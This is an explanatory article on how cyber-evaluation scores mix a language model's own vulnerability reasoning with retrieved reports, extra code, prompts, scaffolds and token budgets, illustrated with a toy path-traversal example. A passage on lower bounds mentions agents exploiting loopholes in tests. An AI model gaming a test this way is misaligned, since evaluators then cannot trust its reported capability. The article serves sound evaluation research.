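# Separating a language model's vulnerability reasoning from retrieval, tools and prompts in cyber evaluations

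## What a cyber evaluation score is made of

A cyber evaluation tests what an AI system can do in computer security. The system usually contains a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to respond to instructions in ordinary language. The task may be to find a flaw in software, build a working attack on it or repair it, and the result normally appears as one score under the model's name. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run.

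Cyber evaluations rarely test a language model alone. Evaluators may paste old vulnerability reports into the prompt, add program code beyond the part in question, word the request carefully, or run the model inside software that lets it search files and execute commands. Any of these can change the score. Many readers want to use the score to judge only the model's vulnerability reasoning, meaning its ability to work out from code whether the code has a security flaw, what kind of flaw, and why.

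### Finding a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner didn't intend, such as reveal another customer's data. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public list of types of software weakness, and Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list of individual known vulnerabilities.

To find a vulnerability in code, an analyst follows a value that an outsider controls from where it enters the program to where it does harm, and checks whether anything on the way stops it. *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test built from 184 published security advisories, describes this path with three terms. The entry point is code that an outsider can reach, such as the function that answers a web request. The critical operation is where the flaw takes effect, and the trace is the ordered path between them.

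Consider an invented web shop that keeps its invoices as files in one folder. A short function fetches them:

```python
def read_invoice(filename):
    path = "invoices/" + filename
    return open(path).read()
```

Nothing in these three lines settles whether the shop has a problem. If the only caller is a nightly job that passes file names from a fixed list, the function is harmless. But suppose the caller is this one:

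```python
def download(request):
    return read_invoice(request.query["file"])
```

Here the file name is whatever the visitor typed into the web address. Two dots in a path mean "the folder above", so a visitor who asks for `../passwords.txt` receives a file from outside the invoice folder. Security researchers call this path traversal (CWE-22). In VulnGym's terms, `download` is the entry point and the call to `open` is the critical operation.

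In real code too, whether a function is vulnerable often depends on code outside it. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) describe a function that crashes with a division by zero if a caller asks it to split data into zero parts. The function's own code doesn't show whether any caller does. They drew 300 functions labelled vulnerable from three popular datasets, confirmed that 151 were vulnerable, and found that identifying the vulnerability in all 151 required information from outside the function, usually how another function behaves or what values callers pass in. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) gives a similar case from PJSIP, an open-source communications library, in which a function reads past the end of a block of memory and the evidence is in a type definition and a caller.

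### Snippets, codebases and capture-the-flag tasks

The simplest kind of test shows the model a snippet of target code and asks whether it is vulnerable. Risse and colleagues surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection from leading venues between 2020 and 2024, and 88% of them defined the task this way, as a yes-or-no judgement on a single function. Such a test is inexpensive to run, and little besides the model affects the answer.

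Whether `read_invoice` is vulnerable depends on the program around it, so the function alone has no correct label. A benchmark builder would label it vulnerable if it came from the shop with the `download` page and safe if it came from the program with the nightly job. A model that sees only the function receives the same input in both cases, so, random variation aside, it gives the same answer and gets one of them wrong. High scores on such data therefore need another explanation, and Risse and colleagues point to word counts as one. They trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, without the code's structure, and it scored about as well as the leading systems. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) drops the yes-or-no score because the answer depends on context, and instead reports several explained findings that hold only under stated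 conditions of use.

Whole-codebase tests provide the entire program. *CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 cases from 188 software projects. In its main task, the system under test receives the code and a written description of a flaw, and must produce a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) covers 920 vulnerabilities in 139 projects and requires the system to find the flaw, trigger it and write a patch. In tests like these, the system has access to the `download` function but must find it among what may be thousands of files. The tests also differ in how much they reveal about the flaw, and CyberGym has several difficulty levels that vary this. A description such as "visitors can read files outside the invoice folder" identifies the flaw, so the system only has to find its location and a working input.

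A capture-the-flag task is a security puzzle in which the solver recovers a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. An evaluator could run the invented shop on a test machine, put the flag in `passwords.txt`, and count the task as solved when the solver returns the flag. The flag is too hard to guess, and there is no dispute about whether the solver found it. However, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) point out in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* that the benchmarks Cybench and NYU CTF Bench measure the exploitation of planted challenges, which is different from discovery in real software. A failure is also hard to interpret, because the solver may have missed the flaw, or may have understood it but got the web request wrong.

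### What surrounds the model

Knowledge retrieval means searching a store of past vulnerability reports and pasting the closest matches into the prompt. For `read_invoice`, the search might return a report on a different shop, whose download page joined a file name supplied by the visitor to a folder name. The model then only has to check whether `read_invoice` has the same kind of flaw. The prompt still doesn't show what calls the function. A bad match, such as a report about memory errors, might lead the model to look for a flaw that isn't there.

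Context supplementation gives the model code or project information beyond the target code. In the invented case, adding one function, `download`, is enough to settle whether `read_invoice` is vulnerable. The choice of what to add matters, because an evaluator who supplied only the functions that `read_invoice` calls would add just `open`, a standard part of the language, which would not help the model.

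The prompt scheme is the wording and structure of the instructions. It may be a plain request or a chain-of-thought prompt, which tells the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. A prompt that requires the model to state where each input comes from may lead it to flag that the origin of `filename` is unknown. Prompts can also supply knowledge. Galea Curmi and Wilde worked with DeepSec, an open-source vulnerability scanner whose full prompt includes a table of vulnerability categories and guidance on avoiding false alarms. If the table lists path traversal, the model has received part of what a retrieved report would have supplied.

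Tools let the model act. With a search command it can look up every caller of `read_invoice`, and with permission to run the shop it can request `../passwords.txt` and see what comes back. The scaffold, which many papers call a harness, is the software that runs the model as an agent and manages its tools, memory, retries and stopping. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the scaffold also controls what the model sees at each step.

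Some of the work of finding a vulnerability may happen outside the model. DeepSec begins with a fast pattern search that picks out suspicious files. The model then investigates those files and rechecks each finding in a separate session with a slightly different prompt. If the pattern search flags every `open` call on a path built from parts, the model is confirming a location that the search chose.

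Output formatting can also change a score. Models answer in prose, but a scoring program requires a verdict, a flaw type and a reason in fixed fields. A model might correctly explain how a visitor escapes the invoice folder and still fail because it never wrote the word "yes". Evaluators can have a second model rewrite the answer in the required form, which corrects the score without adding any insight about the shop.

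### The score as a function

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM4Vuln*, a framework for testing these components separately, put the situation in one line:

R = f_L(T, K, C, P, I)

- R is the result: whether the code is vulnerable, with the type and cause of the flaw.
- L is the language model. It stands as a subscript because it does the processing, while the letters in brackets are what goes in.
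- T is the target code.
- K is vulnerability knowledge retrieved from outside.
- C is context, the additional code around T.
- P is the prompt scheme.
- I is instruction-following, the model's ability to keep to the required output format.

The last letter, for instruction following, fits a little awkwardly because it is an ability of the model, while the others stand for things an evaluator adds. Sun and colleagues list it separately because poor formatting can be mistaken for poor analysis, and because a second model can repair the format.

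The baseline, f_L(T), is the model given only the target code. A model needs some instruction, so in practice the baseline also includes a minimal prompt, but no retrieval, extra context or tools.

The formula lists the inputs to R but gives no rule for computing it, and in particular does not split R into a sum with one part for each input. Suppose two systems each find 60 of 100 flaws, but the first system's model would have found 58 as a bare model, while the second's would have found 5 and owes the rest to retrieved reports and caller code. The same value of R fits both cases and everything in between, and the only way to tell them apart is to run the model again with some of the inputs removed.

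Even then, a component may not have a fixed share of the score. A weak model might miss the flaw in `read_invoice` when it has only the old report, miss it again when it has only `download`, and find it when it has both. Neither component's separate contribution can then be stated as a percentage, because the effect of each depends on whether the other is present. This is called an interaction. Models and scaffolds can interact as well. On the 31 hardest advisories in VulnGym, Ji and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected 7 under the OpenHands scaffold and 3 under Claude Code, while GLM-5.2 detected 2 under OpenHands and 4 under Claude Code. These counts are small, and chance could explain part of the reversal, but they don't support the idea that a scaffold adds the same amount to every model.

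The formula also has no separate term for tools or for the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt. Sun and colleagues could manage without them. In their experiment a conventional analysis program collected the surrounding code in advance, so that every model received the same C. Tests of agents need at least two further inputs, which one might write S for the scaffold with its tools and B for the budget:

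R = f_L(T, K, C, P, I, S, B)

The token budget alone can decide whether a task counts as solved (a token is a word or part of a word). In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved around 8% of the narrow cyber tasks only when the budget was at least 10 million tokens. When AISI tracks progress over time, it caps the budget at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold so that results for different models stay comparable. It acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this understates what the models can do.

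Adding more variables does not make the problem easier, because they affect the existing ones. An agent with a search tool fetches `download` itself, so the evaluator no longer sets C beforehand. C then depends on the tools, the budget, and whether the model searches. AISI has said that it cannot precisely quantify how much scaffold design and model capability each contributed to its cyber results.

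### Overstating and misattributing

A combined score can lead to two mistakes. It overstates the model if it is higher than the model alone would score on the same cases, and it is misattributed if it is right for the system but readers credit the wrong part. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate failures of measurement. Its example of overstatement concerns harmful replies to attack prompts, but the distinction also applies to vulnerability tests.

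Overstatement and misattribution often occur together. In one planted-flaw test by Riegler and colleagues, a pipeline recovered 9 of 9 flaws while its model alone could trigger 0 of 9, so reporting the 9 as the model's score would make both mistakes. Misattribution can also occur alone. Suppose a team accurately reports that its system finds 60 flaws and its bare model 40, but credits the extra 20 to its store of old reports when the caller code produced them. The team may then spend the next year enlarging the wrong component. A system's score can also understate the model's ability. Irrelevant material in the prompt may make the system perform worse than its bare model, and readers will then blame the model for failures that the material caused.

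An evaluator needs only one additional run, with the bare model on the same cases, to expose an overstatement, but finding misattribution among the components requires a series of runs that change them separately.

### Who relies on the scores

According to Zhang and colleagues, people read the same agent score in three incompatible ways. When they compare models, they treat it as a property of the model. When they follow a benchmark over time, they treat it as a sign of the field's progress, and when they decide what to deploy, they treat it as a property of the whole agent. Only the last reading is well defined without further experiments.

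Developers compare their own models with their competitors', and outside organizations do some of the testing. In June 2026 Irregular, a testing lab that works with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, released a benchmark of offensive tasks such as running code on someone else's machine, as Axios reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). Government testers also publish comparisons of models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint product of AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), charts the success rates of Kimi K3 and other models at building attacks from known vulnerabilities. AISI says it tracks the pace of progress to help governments prepare. In the United States, federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking the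 most advanced models, according to The Next Web's *AI’s hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026).

A company that buys a complete scanner can use the scanner's score if its own code resembles the test code. If it licenses only the model and plans to run it under its own software, it needs to know how much of that score the model would keep without the rest of the scanner.

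Regulators can act on such findings. Since August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk and, if necessary, restrict their availability. Riegler and colleagues also describe a US export-control directive from June 2026 that suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both off for all customers. As Anthropic understood it, the directive was prompted by a method that amounted to asking a model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company replied that the vulnerabilities were relatively simple and that other public models could find them without any special method. The two sides had no agreed baseline for measuring how much the method had added. The restriction ended on 30 June, after CAISI had tested the models' safeguards.

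## Deciding whether to measure the model alone or the best system built on it

An agreed baseline would have shown how much the disputed method added to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but not how dangerous the two models were, because that depends on the best method anyone could use with them. An evaluator therefore has to decide what the score will be used for before choosing what to test.

### Three quantities and the decisions they serve

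Evaluators may want any of three numbers. The bare-model score is the share of test cases that the model gets right with a minimal prompt and nothing else. A component gain is the change in score when the evaluator adds one component, such as retrieved reports, and holds the rest fixed. The ceiling is the highest score that any available system gets out of the model. If F is the share of cases that a set-up gets right, and the other letters keep their earlier meanings, then:

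- bare-model score = F_L(T)
- gain from retrieval = F_L(T, K, C, P) − F_L(T, C, P)
- ceiling = the largest F_L(T, K, C, P, I, S, B) over every available choice of what surrounds the model

Some invented scores, for two models on a test with 100 flaws, show how far these can diverge.

| Flaws found | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 30 | 40 |
| Bare model plus retrieved reports | 45 | 42 |
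| Best system anyone has built | 70 | 60 |

A company that plans to run a model with few tools and little retrieval should license B. A team already committed to A should build a store of old reports, which would help it find 15 more flaws, compared with only 2 more for a team using B. An official assessing how dangerous a release would be should worry more about A, because a capable attacker will use the best system available.

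If the official looks only at the bare-model scores, B seems more dangerous. The ceilings don't give a fair comparison of the models either, since the gap between 70 and 60 may only mean that engineers spent a year on A's system and a week on B's. If the team using B relies on a gain measured on A, it will expect to find 15 more flaws but find only 2 more.

When AISI tracks progress, it deliberately caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, so it doesn't measure the most a model can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks on every attempt under this cap, and all six without it. Uncapped success rates were so high that AISI could no longer calculate how long a task each model can handle, so the cap keeps the comparison usable. Even then, the comparison holds only for the chosen budget. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's general model GPT-5.6 Sol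 did better on the ExploitBench test than its specialist GPT-5.6-Cyber in the standard setting of 300 turns, but the gap narrowed at 600.

Evaluators can easily credit a gain to the wrong component. *Proof of Time* (2026), a test of how well models judge scientific ideas, compared models with and without tools. The tools gave access only to a frozen collection of evidence, so any gain had to come from better use of the same material. Accuracy rose from near zero to roughly two-thirds on one family of tasks, but the effect varied greatly between families. The runs with tools also allowed up to 50 messages, so some of the gain came from the extra budget.

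Release decisions often depend on whether anyone can rule out a capability, so they depend on what the best system built on the model can do. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. It later released the model as GPT-6 Astra and rated it Critical for cybersecurity (OpenAI, 2026). A low score for the model alone would not have shown whether it had those capabilities.

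Elicitation is the effort put into getting a model to show the most it can do. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched both to what likely misusers could do and to the model's expected use, according to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework half marks on this point because the framework listed elicitation methods without showing that they matched the efforts of potential attackers.

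The choice of what to measure also determines how much to standardise. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, recommends in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluators always score outputs in the same way. Whether they also use the same prompts and settings for every model should depend on the purpose of the evaluation, since evaluators learn little about what a model could do from a prompt that suits it badly.

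### What larger token budgets revealed

The best evidence that plain set-ups understate what models can do comes from tests with larger token budgets. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the testing lab Irregular each reran part of their private cyber tests with unusually large budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. They found that recent models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

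In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds 4 points, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens adds about 13, and gaining another 13 requires a billion tokens. The average run at the 50-million-token limit cost only around $10, but a reliable estimate is expensive because it needs many tasks and repeated runs.

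Irregular proposes choosing a budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when the budget is too small for any attempt to succeed, falls as successes appear, and rises again once extra tokens only prolong runs that will fail. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for someone trying to limit spending. It may be far too small to reach the system's ceiling, though, because a well-funded attacker can keep paying after the cost per success starts to rise.

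AISI could not say precisely how much of the improvement came from the models rather than the scaffold. To make long runs possible, it had added a compaction tool, which lets a model keep track of more history within the limited amount of text it can process at once. The longest runs therefore combined a larger token budget with extra software. Newer models gained more than older ones under the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the ability to use a large budget depends partly on the model. However, that comparison does not show what any of the models would have scored at 50 million tokens without compaction.

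Simulated network attacks gave a similar result. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports tests of seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau observed, and required no particular technical skill from the operator. Models also improved at a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, from an average of 1.7 corporate-network steps completed by GPT-4o to 9.8 by Opus 4.6. Newer models have since completed both simulations, but this doesn't change the finding about budgets.

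The token budget also changes how fast models appear to improve. AISI measures progress with a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. AISI found that raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased the horizon at the current frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the past year, the growth trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million. AISI's older estimate of 4.7 months covers a longer period, starting in late 2024. AISI does not predict that these trends will last a year, but if they did, doubling every 80 days would multiply the horizon by about 24, and doubling every 45 days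 would multiply it by about 280.

A cap has this effect because it cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI studied 78 of its own tasks and 211 software tasks from the research group METR, and found that the tokens needed to complete a task grow roughly as a power of the time a skilled human would take, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1. Newer models are the ones that can attempt long tasks, so they lose the most from a small budget.

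How much extra tokens help depends on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that all ten models tested on 71 capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, a medical test, going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added 0.3 points. Extra tokens may help more on cyber tasks because an agent can run its attack and see whether it worked. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models on general tasks and found that performance plateaued in longer runs. Parallel attempts helped less than they might have because models often failed to recognise their own correct answers. However, that work excluded methods that compress an agent's history, and AISI relied on one, so the two sets of results conflict less than they first appear to.

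### AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments

A larger budget is only one way to elicit more. Evaluators can also improve the prompt, add tools, have the model produce several answers and keep the best, or set several copies of it to criticise each other. According to AISI, research indicates that elicitation techniques can bring improvements comparable to those from 5 to 20 times more computing in training. But an evaluator who tries many things will find some that appear to work by luck. In July 2025, in its *Science of Evaluations* series, AISI published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which summarises a checklist for its own teams. The international guidance adds working details. Put in the order in which a team would carry them out, the steps are these:

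1. Establish a baseline, so that there is something to measure an improvement against.
2. Choose the type of analysis in advance. A team might decide, for instance, to compare average scores on the same cases.
3. Run a pilot study. The international guidance suggests setting aside 2 to 5 cases for trying things by hand and reading the model's answers closely.
4. Divide the remaining cases so that nothing leaks from tuning into the final test. The guidance suggests 70–80% of cases for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, as a rule of thumb.
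5. Improve the set-up on the tuning cases. AISI's checklist covers fixing egregious failures, making sure the model uses its tools properly, and exhausting prompt techniques such as chain-of-thought. The team records each change, the reason for it and its effect.
6. Run the finished set-up on the evaluation cases, which nobody has looked at during tuning.
7. Report failures as well as successes in a common format, so that colleagues don't repeat dead ends.

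The division of cases in step 4 helps keep a team from mistaking chance for a better prompt. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on 100 cases and every prompt has a true success rate of 50%. Chance alone moves each score by about 5 points either way. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will on average score about 59%, and the team will report a 9-point gain that doesn't exist. On separate evaluation cases, the winning prompt would score around 50%.

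Holding out cases for the final evaluation makes its result imprecise when the test is small. If a team with 100 cases holds out 24, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points, which is too wide to detect most gains from individual components. For this reason, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the absolute number of cases matters more than the percentages.

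### Why a measured score is a lower bound

If one system built on a model solves 40% of the tasks in a test, the model's ceiling on those tasks is at least 40%, because the ceiling is the highest score among all available systems built on that model. Someone may later raise the ceiling by finding a better prompt, but a worse prompt cannot lower it. A larger budget cannot lower it either, even if the model performs worse when it runs for too long, because the best system could stop earlier.

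Failures are less informative than successes, because the model may lack the ability or may have run out of tokens, misread the output format or refused the request. OpenAI (2026) says some outside cyber evaluations lower a model's safeguards to avoid refusals and measure its underlying capability.

Even a result that a developer describes as the most a model can do is only a lower bound on what the best system built on that model can do. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". Maximum effort may well give the best result among the model's own settings, but another scaffold or a larger budget could still do better.

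The bound holds only if the successes are genuine. Agents sometimes exploit loopholes in a test, and NIST advises evaluators to close these and to set clear rules in the prompt. A model may also have memorised the answers, or the team may have tuned its prompt on the cases used for the final score. Chance can also raise a score, since 40% on 50 tasks is compatible with a true rate as low as about 27%. A careful evaluator would therefore read the transcripts of the successful runs, then use the lower end of the margin of error as the bound.

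A system's score is a lower bound on the ceiling but not on the bare-model score. In the planted-flaw test by Riegler and colleagues, an official concerned with attackers needs the pipeline's score of 9 out of 9, even though the model alone scored 0. The official should also check how the same pipeline scores with an older, freely available model. If it also scores 9, the new model adds no danger on this test, however high its ceiling.

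A lower bound on capability can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. In practice, developers leave a margin. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes safety buffers, in which a developer sets its alert threshold at test results it believes are some amount of computing, or some number of months, short of the dangerous level. The buffer is only as reliable as the developer's estimate of how much further elicitation could raise the score, and the token-budget results suggest this estimate can be badly wrong.

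Evaluators can narrow the problem by specifying who must be able to build the system. AISI points out that malicious actors differ in technical skill, expertise and access to computing. It is much easier to estimate the most a criminal could do with a standard scaffold and $100 than the most a state intelligence agency could do. Even the criminal's limit rises over time, because token prices keep falling and $100 buys more.

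### Whether there is a bare model to measure

A sceptic could reject the first of the three quantities, the "bare-model score", because no run measures the model alone. Every run has a prompt, an output format, a token limit and a setting for how random the model's answers can be. It also depends on a provider's servers, and different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. A bare-model score would therefore be just the score of another, rather poor system.

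Findings by McFadyen and colleagues support this objection. Letting models submit more than one answer raised scores by 6 to 17 percentage points on five tests outside cybersecurity, yet few readers would think of the number of permitted submissions as a component. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that evaluators should treat such choices as part of the measurement's definition. Their experiments used a single scaffold, so scores may depend on set-up more than they could observe.

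The objection is right that the baseline is a convention, but an evaluator can still measure the gain from adding a component. The evaluator picks a short prompt, a format and a budget, and calls the result bare. If one prompt gives 40% and an equally plain one gives 50%, nothing in the model makes either its true score. The gain, however, is the difference between two arms that share the same prompt, format and budget and differ only in the added component. That difference is well defined even if the evaluator has never observed a model with no prompt.

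The measured gain from a component still depends on the convention used to set the baseline. Suppose retrieved reports raise a score from 40 to 55 under one plain prompt and from 50 to 56 under another. Both gains, 15 and 6 points, are correct. They differ because the second prompt already supplies some of what the reports supply, which is the interaction described earlier. An evaluator can report the gain together with its baseline, or measure it under two or three reasonable baselines and give the range.

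The sceptic's point is a bigger problem for comparisons between models. If model A beats model B under one minimal prompt and loses under another, the evaluator should report that the ranking depends on the prompt rather than call either the better bare model. If A wins under every reasonable convention, the sceptic's point doesn't affect the choice between them. McFadyen and colleagues similarly recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range.

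Reasoning models are trained to produce a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, so some of what used to belong to the prompt scheme, P, now belongs to the model, L. In March 2024, METR (2024) listed chain-of-thought reasoning among the abilities that the scaffolding and tools around a model should provide. Given the invented function `read_invoice`, an older model might have needed a chain-of-thought prompt before it traced where `filename` comes from. A reasoning model may do this without one.

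Newer models may also benefit less from retries. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten separate attempts on the same total budget. Newer models generally gained less than older ones from splitting the budget, and on a mathematics test three of the newest did worse with ten attempts than with one. One explanation is that newer models correct their own mistakes during a run, so they have less need of software that restarts them. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from six models and excludes the cyber tasks.

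Reasoning models complicate comparisons across generations. Suppose an older model scores 30 on its own and 45 with a chain-of-thought prompt, and a reasoning model scores 50 on its own. Unaided performance has improved by 20 points, but someone who already used the better prompt gains only 5 by switching. Evaluators can't restore the old boundary between model and prompt by turning the reasoning off, because a model trained to answer after long reasoning may be unusually poor without it. Many reasoning models have an adjustable effort setting, which the evaluator must fix as part of the baseline, along with the prompt and the budget.

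## Choosing test cases that the model cannot answer from memory

An evaluator can remove retrieved reports, extra code and tools, but not what the model remembers from training. Published vulnerabilities leave a lot of text online, including what Galea Curmi and Wilde list: the CVE entry, the security advisory, the code change that fixed the flaw, and the discussion of it on GitHub. When a test case comes from a published flaw, the training data may therefore contain both the code and the answer.

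### How memory passes for reasoning

Suppose the invented web shop were a real project and someone had published an advisory about its path traversal flaw. One model might follow `filename` from the visitor's request to the `open` call and conclude that the code is vulnerable. Another might recognise the code and repeat the verdict, flaw type and cause from the advisory. Both would be right on all three, but only the first is likely to find the same flaw in a program that nobody has written about.

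Memory also shrinks the measured gain from other components. Suppose a bare model finds 20% of the flaws in unfamiliar code, and retrieved reports raise this to 40%. If the model remembers 30 of the 100 test cases, it gets those right with or without the reports. It then finds 44 flaws without retrieval (30 plus 20% of the other 70) and 58 with it, so the measured gain is 14 points instead of 20.

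*OpenAnt* (2026) notes that Juliet and the OWASP Benchmark, two collections of vulnerable test programs, are public and so probably in the training data of modern models. But models don't necessarily remember everything they were trained on. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) found that models did no measurably better on CVEs that also appeared in their fine-tuning data. Vulnerability datasets often attach a CVE number to every function that a fix touched, so the training data could include the number without the flawed function. The paper estimates that 84% of the apparently contaminated training samples held nothing useful to memorise.

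*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) also found little sign that models relied on memory. On five types of flaw in C and C++ code, models made reasoning errors about as often on CVEs collected after their training date as on public benchmarks. These results suggest that evaluators shouldn't assume a high score comes from memory just because the CVEs are old, but models may still be able to answer other test sets from memory.

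Evaluators can run simple checks for memorisation on a particular test set. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) gave three models only the identifiers of OWASP Benchmark cases, such as "BenchmarkTest00171", and asked which were vulnerable. The models scored between 49.8% and 51.6%, no better than chance, so they had not memorised the answers by identifier, but they could still have recognised the code itself. The researchers also searched 15,636 agent logs for phrases such as "I've seen this before" and found none, though a model can use a memory without mentioning it.

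### Other ways the answer gets in

An agent with web access can look up an advisory it doesn't remember. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a test of building software from scratch, switched off network access in one set of runs so that agents could not fetch public solutions. Evaluators of vulnerability detection can do the same.

The project's own history can also contain the answer. Most projects track their code with Git, a program that stores past versions and a note on each change. If an evaluator copies a whole project and resets it to the vulnerable version, the later fix may still be in the stored history, where an agent with a command line can read it. Supplying the vulnerable version's files without the Git history prevents this.

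Comments in the code can give the answer to the scoring software as well as to the model. In the planted-flaw test by Riegler and colleagues, an early version of the program that extracted findings searched the target code for CWE numbers. Comments in that code named the planted flaws, so the program reported 100% recall whether or not the pipeline had found them. After the team removed the labels and tightened the rules for what counted as a finding, a five-agent version of the pipeline found 8 of the 9 flaws. An evaluator can catch this error by scoring a run with blank model output. If the score is above zero, the answers are leaking from somewhere else.

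Retrieval leaks the answer if the knowledge store contains the test item's own report. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues split their data for Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, by date. The store held reports from January 2021 to July 2023, and the test cases came from projects audited afterwards. They could not split the Java and C/C++ data this way because GPT-4.1 generated the stored reports from general CWE descriptions, so the reports have no dates. GPT-4.1 may also have based some of them on real flaws from its training data.

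Extra context can also give the model hints. Some of the additional code that Sun and colleagues supplied came from functions named in the reports on the vulnerable cases, so someone who already knew the answer had in effect chosen what the model should look at.

### What renaming can and cannot show

The simplest defence against answers from memory is to change the names in the code. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rename the functions and variables in their test cases and rewrite the comments, but leave the statements unchanged. For Solidity, they also published results on the original code, so readers can check what renaming did. The F1 scores below come from the arm with extra context, a plain prompt and no retrieved knowledge. The test cases date from August 2023 to January 2024.

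| Model | Training data ends | F1, renamed | F1, original names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | June 2024 | 4.30 | 10.87 |
| o4-mini | May 2024 | 22.05 | 22.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | June 2024 | 17.11 | 19.74 |
| QwQ-32B | November 2024 | 39.46 | 37.50 |
| Phi-3 | October 2023 | 13.07 | 13.07 |
| Llama-3 | March 2023 | 10.46 | 11.76 |
| All six, pooled | | 18.42 | 19.49 |

GPT-4.1 lost more than half its score after the renaming, but the counts are small. Each of the 51 vulnerable functions counted three times, and GPT-4.1 got 15 of the 153 right before the renaming and 6 after. Every count in this arm is a multiple of three, so the drop probably comes from three functions. After the renaming, GPT-4.1 also flagged slightly more of the vulnerable code (69 of 153, up from 63), but it named the wrong type of flaw more often. Without the extra context, its F1 was 6.98 with both sets of names.

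GPT-4.1 scored higher with the original names in nine of the 12 combinations of knowledge, context and prompt, lower in two and the same in one. The original names may have helped it, although the 12 results are not independent because they reuse the same functions.

Even a clear drop in score when names are changed would not prove that a model had relied on memory, because names also carry meaning. The name `withdraw_all` suggests what to check even to a model that has never seen the code. Llama-3's training data ends before the test period, so it can't include the reports, yet the model's score still changed by about one function.

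A stable score doesn't rule memory out either. Here is the invoice function after renaming:

```python
def f1(a):
    b = "invoices/" + a
    return open(b).read()
```

Renaming leaves the folder name, the order of the steps and the call to `open` unchanged. In a long function, the sequence of calls and constants may be distinctive enough for a model to recognise the code under any names. Four of the six models have training data that extends past the end of the test period, so they could have been trained on the original code and its report. The average could therefore have stayed nearly unchanged either because the models remembered nothing or because they recognised the code despite the new names.

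Older experiments show that names in code can affect a model's answers even when memory plays no part. In December 2023, Ullah, Han and colleagues tested eight models on 228 pieces of code in *Can Large Language Models Identify And Reason About Security Vulnerabilities?*, using a framework now known as SecLLMHolmes. They wrote 48 of the pieces by hand, took 30 from real projects, and made the other 150 by altering handwritten code. Changing names or adding library functions led PaLM2 to wrong answers in 26% of cases and GPT-4 in 17%.

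Those two percentages combine several kinds of change. In the detailed results for five models, random renaming turned only 15 of 360 answers from right to wrong, while misleading names, such as labelling an unsafe function "non-vulnerable", turned 106 of 360. The models can't have memorised code that the researchers had just written, so these errors came from relying on the names.

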